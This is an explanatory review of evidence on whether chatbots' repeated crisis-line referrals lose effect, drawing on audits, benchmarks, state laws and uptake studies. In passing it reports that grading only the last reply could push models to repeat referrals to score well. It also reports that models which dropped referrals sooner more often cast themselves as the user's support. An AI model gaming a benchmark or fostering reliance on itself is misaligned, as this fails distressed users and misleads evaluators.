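# Do Repeated Scripted Crisis Referrals Lose Their Effect on Chatbot Users?

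## What a scripted crisis referral is and what losing effect would mean

A scripted crisis referral is a message, worded much the same each time, that points a user at possible risk to a crisis line or other outside help. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usually give one when a user mentions thoughts of suicide or self-harm. A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained people talk with someone in acute distress. The best known in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Someone who confides in a chatbot for months may see the referral many times, and it may not have the same effect the tenth time as it did the first.

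An invented but typical referral runs like this:

> I'm really sorry you're feeling this way, and I'm concerned about your safety. You don't have to face this alone. If you're in the US, you can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, at any hour. It's free and confidential. If you live somewhere else, I can help you find a local line. If you are in immediate danger, please call your local emergency number.

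The parts of this message are conventional. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), a study of how language models answer people in distress, includes a model instruction that follows clinicians' guidelines and sets out nearly the same sequence: concern, care for the writer's safety, 988 with its hours and cost, and an offer to look up other numbers. Chatbots reliably send such messages when a user first shows distress. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots and found a referral in the first reply 99.7% of the time.

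The message can reach the user in two ways. The chatbot may write it because its developer trained it to, with wording that varies slightly between replies, or a separate program may display a fixed notice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs a small AI model called a classifier on active conversations and shows a banner with crisis resources when the classifier flags one. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a similar small notice with wording such as "Help is available".

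Some reasons for using a fixed text have to be inferred. It appears at once, gives every user the same working number, and can be checked by clinicians in advance, which would be impossible for millions of improvised replies. Two other reasons have some documentary support. The first is legal. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol that includes a notification referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute doesn't prescribe any wording, but a standard notice is easy to log and show to a court. The second reason is that models make mistakes, and a prewritten notice leaves less room for them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safety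 training can degrade over a long exchange, so ChatGPT might point to a hotline early on but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own safeguards.

### From detection to contact

A referral leads to a conversation with a person only if several steps happen in order. The system has to detect the risk and show the message. The user has to notice it, read it, believe that it applies, and act on it, and then somebody has to answer.

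Detection can fail by missing a person in danger or by raising a false alarm, which is a referral or alert shown to someone who is not in the danger it assumes. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by staff of the company Sword Health, tested a detector on simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. The detector caught 92% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones, counting self-harm and harm to others together. For self-harm alone, it raised practically no false alarms in the simulations, but on real Reddit posts it flagged 6% of the safe ones and missed 12% of the risky ones. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when most conversations are safe. If one conversation in a hundred involved real risk, a detector with the Reddit figures would raise nearly seven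 false alarms for every true one.

Companies also accept some false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's system looks for fiction with strong themes of suicide and for users who want to help someone else. The company explains in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who could use it. That choice is defensible for any single referral, though any harm from it would build up over many referrals.

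Detection, the first step in the chain, can also fail because of earlier referrals. A person who has worked out that certain statements bring up the referral may rephrase them next time or keep quiet, which leaves the system with nothing to detect.

A chatbot can stop showing a referral without any change in how the user would respond to it. Anthropic's banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after it is shown, and many chatbots stop giving the referral once a user has declined it. If fewer users contact a crisis service late in a conversation, the reason may be that they saw fewer referrals.

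Habituation would make users less likely to notice and read a referral. It is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repetition, and the response partly recovers after a break. The definition that *Habituation to pain* quotes from a 2009 revision by Rankin and colleagues excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. A habituated user can still see the message but has learned, without deciding to, that it needs no response. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), one user interviewed about chatbots that decline to engage described "boilerplate language you start to recognize", even when the system had worked it into an otherwise ordinary reply. One would expect users to recognize a text before they stop responding to it, but recognition alone doesn't show that they have stopped.

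A user who reads every word may still not believe the message applies to them, because it has appeared before when nothing was wrong. Hospital researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect, in which false alarms wear down trust until staff disregard a genuine one. They usually discuss it as part of alarm fatigue, which here means a declining response to alerts among people who receive many of them, whatever the cause. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications, found no agreed definition, and proposed one that combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitization. Alarm fatigue is therefore an outcome that several mechanisms can produce, possibly including habituation. In hospitals, where the term comes from, staff receive alerts about patients, but a chatbot user receives alerts about themselves.

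Somebody who believes the message may still not act on it. One possible reason is reactance, which is resistance to a message that feels like pressure or a limit on one's freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats it as the motivational state of a person whose freedom is under threat. *Receptive to an authoritative voice* distinguishes it from passively ignoring a message, since reactance can push people towards the opposite of what the message recommends. After a chatbot told him to see a doctor, one user in the study by Tang and colleagues said that he obviously knew he could and that the advice was "infantilizing" him. He had read and understood the advice, so his response was very different from habituation.

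Help negation, the tendency of people with stronger suicidal thoughts to be less willing to seek help, operates at the same point but does not depend on repetition. *The Perceived Stigma Reduction Expressed by Young Adults* cites an Australian online survey in which respondents with suicidal thoughts had more negative attitudes to seeking help, and lower intentions to seek it, than respondents without them. However, *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a systematic review, found that current or past suicidal thoughts were associated with more help-seeking. Users also have their own reasons for not seeking help, which researchers call barriers. Another of Tang's interviewees worried that contacting 988 could bring the police to the door for a welfare check.

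The last link, getting through to the crisis line, lies outside the chatbot. OpenAI advises users who find a line busy to keep trying, or to use text or chat while they wait. A person who waited and gave up has a reason to skip the next referral, and rewording the message would not remove that reason.

### Why "users ignore it" explains so little

Most complaints about crisis referrals are that people see them and do nothing, and every failure just described looks like that from the outside. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven links held 80% of the time. A person at risk would then have about a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of reaching someone. If any one link dropped to 40%, that chance would fall to about 10%, whether users had stopped noticing the message, stopped believing it, begun to resent it, or found the line busy.

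A real case is no easier to interpret. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to conversational AI during a mental health crisis, includes one respondent who grew frustrated because the system "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This person went to sleep without calling. The frustration suggests reactance, and habituation looks unlikely because people seldom get annoyed by something they have stopped noticing. But respondents in the study were overwhelmingly wary of human help systems, so this one might also have declined a single, perfectly phrased referral. Going to sleep was not clearly a bad outcome either. The study treats it as less desirable than a positive step, but as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. A log of referrals and clicks would show only that the person did not act on the referral.

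A referral can lose its effect for different reasons, and these need different fixes. Changing how the message looks might restore attention, but it wouldn't help with users who have learned that the detector is usually wrong, and it might further irritate those who already feel nagged. Better detection would reduce false alarms but not fear of the police. Counting the users who called a crisis line isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

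### Three claims that are easy to merge

Critics of scripted referrals tend to conflate the claims that the message never worked much, that it works less each time, and that repeating it does harm. To separate these claims, let *e*(*n*) be the effect of the *n*th referral on a given person, defined as the chance that they contact help if the message appears minus the chance that they would have done so at that same moment without it.

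If the message never worked much, *e*(1) is already close to zero, and there is little effect to lose through fatigue. Later evidence will show that few people call after seeing such a message. That alone does not establish that *e*(1) is small, because the effect depends on how many more people call than would have called anyway.

"Losing effect" means that *e*(*n*) shrinks as *n* grows, for the same person at a similar level of danger. Falling uptake (the share of people shown a referral who go on to contact the help it names) is weak evidence of this. Suppose a referral is shown to 1,000 users, of whom 900 will never call and 100 have an even chance of calling each time they see it. The first showing produces 50 calls, an uptake of 5%. If those who called then drop out, the second showing reaches 950 people and produces 25 calls, about 2.6%, and the third produces an uptake of about 1.4%.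 The rate roughly halves each time because the people willing to call leave first, even though no one's chance of calling has changed. Help negation could produce a similar decline, since users with the strongest suicidal thoughts may well trigger the most referrals while being the least inclined to follow any of them.

The claim of harm is that *e*(*n*) turns negative at some point, or that the message has a bad effect *e* does not measure, such as making the user more distressed or less willing to be honest. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that scripted referrals and refusals can feel like rejection and may leave distressed users isolated. It is a conceptual paper without an experiment, and it groups "I can't continue this conversation" with "please call 988". Being cut off in the middle of a confession might well hurt, but that would be more a reason not to end the conversation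 than a reason not to name a crisis line. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, one user reports that the prompts escalate distress and anger, particularly when they interrupt an account of the past. There is no reason to doubt this, but the report cannot show what would have happened without the prompts, and anger at the time need not mean harm in the end. One man whom Tang and colleagues interviewed was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, but later decided it had been right.

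Each claim would lead to a different policy. A message that never worked should be replaced. One that loses its effect with repetition should be shown less often or varied. One that does harm when repeated should not be repeated, even if it helped the first time.

### Repetition over minutes and over months

Ten referrals in half an hour are a different experience from ten referrals between January and June, and research on habituation separates the two cases. *Learning in Plants*, a review that applies the general characteristics of habituation to a plant, distinguishes short-term from long-term habituation by how long the learning lasts. It also notes that habituation is faster when the stimulus repeats more rapidly, and that the response recovers when the stimulus is withheld for long enough. *Habituation revisited*, by Rankin and colleagues, added long-term habituation to the standard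 list of characteristics. This evidence comes from simple responses across many species, not from people reading a paragraph about suicide, but it gives a reason to expect that a pause helps after referrals in quick succession and may not undo the effect of referrals repeated over months.

The mechanisms also apply unequally to repetition within one conversation and repetition over months. Within one conversation, a user has often just told the chatbot why they will not call. They then take a second identical referral as proof that their answer was ignored, which makes resentment more likely than inattention. Over months, a user has time to accumulate false alarms and learn which topics trigger the message. But their circumstances may also have changed by the time it next appears, so that a referral that was useless in March is timely in May. The respondent who kept hearing about a helpline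 was describing a single conversation, while Tang's interviewee who had come to recognize the boilerplate was describing long use, so neither account can substitute for the other. Tang's interviewee also thought the same softened language could feel gentler to newcomers.

Direct evidence on either timescale is missing. Searches of preprints, the wider web and news reports up to December 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned people to see or not see repeated chatbot referrals and then measured whether they sought help. Nepal and colleagues come closest to studying repetition. They tested up to ten refusals in a row, but with scripted users, and they describe the effect of continued engagement on help-seeking as untested. Tang and colleagues interviewed real users, but only six, and about refusals in general. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many referrals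 they issued, but not how many people followed one. For most links in the chain, the available evidence therefore comes from crisis lines, computer security warnings and hospital alarms, where the message, the reader and the stakes are all somewhat different.

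## How chatbots trigger and repeat crisis referrals

A chatbot that writes its own referrals composes each reply from the whole conversation so far. If someone mentions suicide and later asks about dinner, the earlier message can prompt a second referral even though the user hasn't mentioned suicide again. How often that happens depends largely on how the developer trained the model. When a separate classifier displays a banner, each new worrying message can trigger the banner again unless the company limits how often it appears, as Anthropic does with a gap of about two hours.

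A new chat usually contains no record of the referrals a user declined in earlier ones. Nepal and colleagues ran test conversations with no memory of one another, and nearly every one produced a referral in the first reply. Unless the app carries memories over, someone who opens a new chat on each bad night can therefore expect a referral each time, however many they have declined. This is probably the main way referrals accumulate over months, though there seems to be no public count of referrals per user.

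The same model can behave differently depending on what a company has added around it. In *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 suicide-related prompts to five models. They sent each prompt 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the API, which software developers use to reach a model directly. For prompts that clinicians had rated very high risk, the models gave a direct answer 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% through the apps. Something added to the apps, perhaps hidden instructions or a filter, made the difference. A reply can both answer a question and name a crisis line, so these figures don't show how often the apps refer people to one.

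Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, made a similar comparison in August 2026 but found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API. The two findings may be compatible because Cantor and colleagues sent single prompts, while Transluce simulated long conversations with people in crisis and scored 14 kinds of behavior. The extra caution in the apps may apply mainly to blunt questions.

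Separate filters can also repeat themselves rigidly. In *DistressBench*, Scale AI's test of 25 models, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) noticed that one model, Claude Fable 5, sometimes returned nothing. In 46 test conversations, it went blank at exactly the same points in all three runs, whereas its ordinary answers were never identical word for word. They concluded that a fixed filter probably stood in front of the model, but they couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. The filter fired on 34.2% of conversations that showed escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning.

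This filter produced silence instead of a referral, so it is only indirect evidence about crisis banners, but a banner that responds to the wrong cues would presumably work the same way. A user whose usual way of talking triggered it would see it repeatedly, whether or not they were in danger. Classifiers can also miss signs of danger. According to Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page by an app maker, one consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts.

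### What chatbots do when the user declines

The most detailed evidence on repetition comes from a September 2026 audit in which Nepal and colleagues ran 150 conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that the team's clinicians adapted from the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard tool for assessing risk. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intent to act. Whenever a reply contained a referral, the researchers declined it with a scripted line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", up to ten times. They then asked to change the subject and sent ten scripted lines about medieval history, regardless of the chatbot's replies.

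The team's main measure was persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. They counted any suggestion to contact a person or service outside the conversation, including a friend, and even advice to be near someone. A chatbot could therefore be persistent without repeating a script.

The chatbots' first replies were very similar. Nearly all named a specific resource such as a crisis line, and 72.6% also asked about the user's safety. The chatbots diverged after the user first refused the referral. Claude Opus 5.5 kept giving referrals through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through an average of 9.94. Eight chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still giving a referral after the tenth refusal. Flagship models were among both the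 most and the least persistent.

A selection of the chatbots shows how little one behavior predicts another:

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% |
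| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped giving the referral almost immediately but kept asking whether the user was safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral nearly every time but hardly ever asked about safety. Across all chatbots, 53.6% of conversations contained a new referral after the user had asked to change the subject, and Claude Opus 5.5 resumed referrals in about three-quarters of its conversations. Some users who had moved on to a topic such as castles would find the new referral caring, while others would resent it.

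Severity made some difference. The chatbots persisted through an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a statement of intent, a gap of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.46) after adjusting for differences between chatbots. Severity had a larger effect on whether they returned to the referral after a change of subject, which they did in 40.0% of the passive conversations and 68.4% of those with intent. The adjusted odds ratio was 10.07, far larger than those percentages suggest, because some chatbots almost always returned to the referral and others almost never did. Severity could make little difference in those chatbots, so its effect in the rest had to be strong. Even so, persistence depended much more on which chatbot a person used than on what they had disclosed.

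In all five product lines where the team could test two consecutive versions, the newer one persisted less. Mean persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. Gemini Flash dropped slightly from near the maximum, and the two Claude lines had already been close to zero. The data can't show why persistence fell. Developers may have decided that nagging doesn't work, or the change may be a side effect of training models to be more agreeable.

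If repetition weakens the message, fewer repeats would help, but what replaces the referral also matters. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, a strong correlation (−0.80). Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what kept the user from seeking it. Barrier reduction interventions start with that question. They are short exchanges that draw out a person's reason for not seeking help and respond to it.

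The audit's design limits what it shows about repetition. The scripted user never explained a refusal, softened it or grew angry, as a real person might. The script also moved on at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that would have resumed referrals on the next turn was counted as having stopped. The team reached the models through the API without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that companies add in their own apps, and the counts exclude any banners those apps would have displayed. The results therefore cover only referrals written by the model, and app users could see more in total.

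### Why a second study seemed to find far fewer referrals

Five days before the date on Nepal's manuscript, TIME published *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, in which Nix (2026) reported on new research and wrote that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". In *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, Voss (2026) attributed to DistressBench the finding that in 35% of test conversations, models recognized the distress but did not refer the user to resources such as hotlines. That finding is hard to reconcile with a referral rate of 99.7% in first replies.

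Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations for DistressBench and a separate checklist for each. Among the conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis, Rein and colleagues found that it missed at least one checklist item about resources 35.3% of the time. An item might call for a particular service or safety step, so a reply could name 988 and still fail. Of 200 such failures that the team read, 94.5% offered some route to human help, including 77% that named a crisis line or emergency service, and 5.5% offered none. If all the conversations outside the 35.3% offered a route, about 2% had no referral of any kind, which is not far from Nepal's result.

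The two studies also covered different points in the conversation. Nepal and colleagues reported on the first reply to an open disclosure, while DistressBench graded only the last reply, which was the third in most of its longer conversations. In 21% of the multi-turn failures that the DistressBench team read, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. The chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study similarly stopped offering one after a refusal.

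When only the last reply is graded, a model that names a crisis line once and then concentrates on listening loses marks for not naming it again. Developers who trained their models to score well would therefore have a reason to make them repeat referrals, whether or not repetition helps anyone. Rein and colleagues defend grading the last reply because it is the one the user actually receives, but the user received the earlier replies too. They also tested giving credit for anything said at any turn. This marked an additional 13.5% of criteria as met and agreed less well with clinicians' labels, but those clinicians had been told to grade the last reply, so the comparison can't show which rule is better.

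Some omissions look like a learned preference more than an oversight. The team showed models their own failed replies beside better ones and asked which message they would send and why. When the missing item concerned resources, the models wrote in 39.4% of their explanations that leaving it out was right. The study does not determine whether the clinicians or the models had better judgment in those cases.

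Subject matter explains some of the remaining gap. DistressBench covers 23 kinds of distress, including psychosis and eating disorders, and much of it is implied, whereas Nepal's opening messages were plain statements about wanting to die. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports tests by the company Mpathic, which likewise found that many systems do fairly well when risk is explicit and struggle when it isn't, although the leading AI companies pay Mpathic to advise them on this problem. In DistressBench, models fully recognized the crisis in only about two-thirds of the scored conversations. The 35.3% figure excludes the other third, where a missing referral would be more likely.

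### The picture a year earlier

Referrals were less dependable in 2025, at least in some products. In a study published in JAMA Network Open that October, Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes the three scenarios they used, which came from health worker training and involved self-harm, sexual assault and a substance use disorder. General assistants such as ChatGPT referred the teenager to specific resources in 73.3% of conversations. Companion chatbots, which play a character or a friend, did so in 11.1%, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*.

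Two of Brewster's three scenarios were not about suicide or self-harm, so the step from 73.3% to 99.7% can't be read as a year's progress. The difference between product types is more informative. Nepal and colleagues tested general-purpose models but no companion chatbots, which people use as a friend or partner, so the near-perfect first replies in their test are little evidence of how companion chatbots respond. Brewster's team found that fewer than half of the companion chatbots had a content policy on self-harm. For some users of these chatbots, the problem in 2025 was getting no referral at all, and no comparably recent test shows whether that has changed.

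### What the law requires

Companion chatbots are the main target of the new state laws. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a crisis protocol and publish its details. From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referral counts each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The office will post the data on its website, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

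An analysis for the California Legislature describes a draft of the bill that would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and to undergo regular independent audits. Under the final law, operators report how many referrals they issued, but that total doesn't show how many people saw a referral or how many times each person saw one.

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, a little before California's. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it covers AI systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalized conversation, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day. The statute, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a notice that refers the user to crisis services. The full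 wording, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires the notice "upon detection" and doesn't distinguish between first and later detections. A cautious lawyer would probably advise sending the notice every time, and might worry about a chatbot that stops sending it after a user refuses help once.

By 2026, nearly a dozen states had passed laws requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal expressions and connect users to crisis resources. Hanson reviews these laws in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. State attorneys general usually enforce them, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue. Several laws require "evidence-based methods" of detection without making clear what qualifies. Connecticut asks operators to respond according to "clinical best practices and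 expertise", and Oregon extends detection to a user's intent to self-harm, which a system would have to infer. Most of the laws require operators to report referral totals, but none sets a threshold at which the chatbot must end the conversation.

It is less clear whether these rules apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An analysis of SB 243 for the California Legislature contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products like Replika that companies explicitly market as companions. A general assistant that many people confide in could fit either category, and its maker may prefer to comply rather than wait for a court to decide.

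### Liability and the case for a guaranteed minimum

The threat of lawsuits may push companies towards blunt standard text. Ateev Mehrotra, a public health professor at Brown University, told TribLive that risk-averse lawyers might settle on a rule of "Anything with the word suicide, don't answer the question", and added that he and his colleagues did not want this. The incentives do favour standard text. A missing notice is easy to prove and can cost an operator $1,000 or more in California. The operator pays nothing for showing an unnecessary notice, even to a user who has seen it thirty times, and gets no legal credit for asking a good question instead.

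The evidence that fear of liability has already made chatbots more repetitive is mixed. If it had changed the models, newer versions should persist more, but in the five pairs that Nepal and colleagues tested, they persisted less, even though California's law had been in force since January. But a company worried about lawsuits might well add its caution in the app, where Nepal and colleagues could not see it. The wide gap that Cantor and colleagues found between apps and APIs fits that explanation, although it does not establish the companies' motive.

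The argument for a guaranteed minimum is that some chatbots do badly without one. A companion product that refers only one distressed teenager in nine gives no reason to trust its operator to decide when to refer. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* reports that none of six major general models met basic clinical safety standards for high-risk situations. A fixed notice appears even when the model's reply is poor, and it gives a number to call even to a user who will read only one line.

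These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for a minimum is strongest at the first referral, when the user may not know the service exists, while the objection to blunt text is stronger by the fifth, when the user certainly knows. The laws described here don't require a chatbot to refuse a conversation or use the same words each time, though companies that paste in the same paragraph and stop there can use the law as an excuse. An operator could instead display a plain notice at every detection, keep it small after the first, and let the model keep discussing the user's problem.

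### How many people this involves

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people a week. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the number is now about 1.5 million if the rate has stayed the same. The headline of SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) refers to chats, but OpenAI counted people, and one person can have several such chats in a week.

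The weekly figure doesn't show how many of the same people return from week to week, which is the most important detail for the question of repetition. If a different 1.5 million users showed these signs each week, 78 million would do so over a year, and most might see a referral only once or twice. If the same 1.5 million showed them every week, a typical chatbot would have shown each of them the crisis line in nearly all 52 weeks. The truth must lie somewhere between, and OpenAI could work it out from its own records.

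## What a crisis referral achieves the first time it is shown

No chatbot company appears to have published the share of its users who contact a crisis line after seeing a referral. The nearest figures come from search engines, which began adding helpline notices to their results in 2010, and from a handful of online services and research apps. This evidence is indirect, because someone typing a query or filling in a survey isn't in the middle of confiding in a chatbot. The figures also measure different things, with some based on clicks, some on calls, and some on people's own reports of whether they got in touch.

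### How many people follow a referral

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* by Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) has the clearest count of calls. An ad for the US national suicide hotline ran for 16 days in 2019 beside searches on 28 suicide-related terms. Google showed it 16,505 times. Users clicked 664 times (4.02% of showings) and made 101 calls (0.61%), so counting clicks as calls would overestimate contact more than sixfold. The share of people who called may differ from 0.61%, because Google counted showings rather than people. Someone who searched five times and called once would appear as one call from five showings.

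The ad's effect, *e*(1), could be smaller than that, because Google's own hotline banner probably appeared above the ad much of the time and some callers would have used the banner if the ad hadn't been there. It could also be larger, because other people may have noted the hotline and called later from another phone, which Google couldn't record. Onie's team also cites a 2010 news report that such banners had in some instances raised calls to the hotline by 10%. A change in total calls is more like *e*(1), but it can't be converted into a chance per person without knowing how many people saw the banner.

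The drop between clicking and making contact was just as steep in Quebec. Ads for the suicide prevention site suicide.ca that dealt with anxiety and depression had click rates of 13.7% and 9.47%. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found that 0.38% of these clicks led to a crisis chat, compared with 1.93% for ads specifically about suicide. Google's notice to people who search for child sexual abuse material is a more distant comparison. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) found that users clicked on a therapy resource in 0.73% of nearly 700,000 sessions, but it didn't count phone calls either.

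Rates are far higher among people who came looking for help. In a Dutch trial that Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, about a third of participants on a suicide prevention website followed the link to its helpline. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* reports a survey of 247 young users of krisenchat, a German service where counselors reply by text message. In it, 48.6% said they had contacted the person or service their counselor recommended. The gap between 0.6% and 49% is probably mostly because krisenchat users were already seeking help, and partly because the survey relied on self-reports instead of counted calls. Chatbot users who mention suicide usually haven't asked for a phone number, so the search figures seem a better guide to how they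 would respond to a referral.

Many social media platforms display hotlines automatically when someone posts or searches about suicide, but little research has examined whether young people use them (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*). *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* describes a project on the Chinese platform Weibo that sent direct messages to 12,486 users whose comments a machine learning model had flagged as suicidal. About a third completed the questionnaire that came with the message. Of the 1,403 respondents whose answers were valid and analyzed, just over half had not sought help from anyone. An unrequested message can therefore reach people whom no service has reached, although filling in a questionnaire is much easier than calling a crisis line.

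The lowest figure comes from an experiment with people at known risk of suicide. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) followed 74 US adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For two weeks, they answered up to six short surveys a day on their phones. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the app could send them ResourceBot, at most once a day. ResourceBot offered crisis resources, followed by a barrier reduction intervention. That approach had raised reported use of crisis services in an earlier trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock).

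The app sent ResourceBot 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 192 times. In 165 follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. These answers came from about 35 people, so the true share who would ever respond by using one could still be as high as 8%. A separate daily survey sent to all participants recorded one call to a crisis line.

Coppersmith's team looked at first encounters with ResourceBot separately because 28 of the 35 people who responded to it did so more than once and might have grown tired of it. In the first encounter, 16 of the 35 confirmed that they were having a hard time and the other 19 skipped the question. Thirteen reached the question about how likely they were to use the resources, and none chose "very likely", so the reluctance was present before ResourceBot was repeated. In later encounters, participants confirmed their distress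 more often, in 106 of 157 cases. However, ResourceBot was never a participant's first referral, because every survey in the study ended with a reminder about the national lifeline and a text line.

Small percentages can still add up to many people. If 1.5 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and each were shown one referral that worked only as well as the 2019 ad, they would make about 9,000 calls a week. Some of those users would have called anyway.

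### Why low uptake is no sign of wear

Even a fresh, well-written referral would probably get low uptake, because many people who see one are not in danger and many who are in danger turn to someone else. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* found that 72.6% of adults who had been through a mental health crisis in the past year sought help. Over half of those who sought help went to a health care provider and 17.5% contacted 988, so only about 13% of all adults in crisis contacted 988 at any point. A smaller survey cited by Coppersmith and colleagues found that 23 of 388 adults in serious distress had ever used it. Compared with those figures, a single notice that prompts one viewer in 160 to call looks less ineffective.

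Help negation may lower the figure further, although the Australian survey and the review of older adults mentioned earlier gave conflicting evidence on whether it exists. Research on self-injury, which people often do without wanting to die, offers some support. *The impact of attitudes as a mediator* found that people who were currently injuring themselves had more negative attitudes to help, and less intention to seek it, than people who had stopped or had never started. The last two groups did not differ from each other. Perhaps the reluctance lasts only as long as the bad period, but people with a better opinion of help may also stop injuring themselves sooner.

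Researchers disagree more about the cause of this reluctance than about whether it exists. In the self-injury study, people with a stronger sense of autonomy were less inclined to seek help, and their attitudes towards help accounted for the whole association. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* found that people who would tell nobody if they had depression were more likely to want no help with suicidal thoughts. It also raises the possibility that people who have failed to get help before come to see asking as futile. If so, their reluctance would be a reasonable conclusion from experience, and a chatbot would have little basis for treating it as a symptom to talk them out of. In a survey of 118 young adults in Oregon with suicidal thoughts, the barriers for those who had never texted a crisis line included embarrassment and doubt about whether help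 works, according to MDedge. In the ResourceBot follow-ups, the most common reason for not using a service was "didn't think it would help" (46%), just ahead of having handled it alone (42%).

Most of this research measures people's stated intentions, but Onie and colleagues recorded behavior in a second campaign, which ran in Australia in 2022. They sorted searches by apparent risk and defined engagement as clicking on a support service or "get help" button, downloading something, or staying on the site for more than two minutes.

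| Type of search | Times ad shown | Clicked | Engaged after clicking | Engaged per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, no mention of suicide | 108,219 | 5.11% | 21.86% | 1.12% |
| Explicit suicidal thoughts or intent | 3,369 | 3.50% | 31.36% | 1.10% |
| Looking for help with suicidal thoughts | 9,079 | 6.33% | 29.74% | 1.88% |

People who searched in explicitly suicidal terms clicked the ad least often, as help negation would predict. Those who did click were more likely to engage with the site than people whose searches showed only distress, so the two groups ended up almost level overall. The high-risk group's click rate may also have been low partly because of the ad itself, which never used the word "suicide" and led to a site meant mainly for people who were not yet in crisis. Searchers in acute danger may have thought it wasn't for them.

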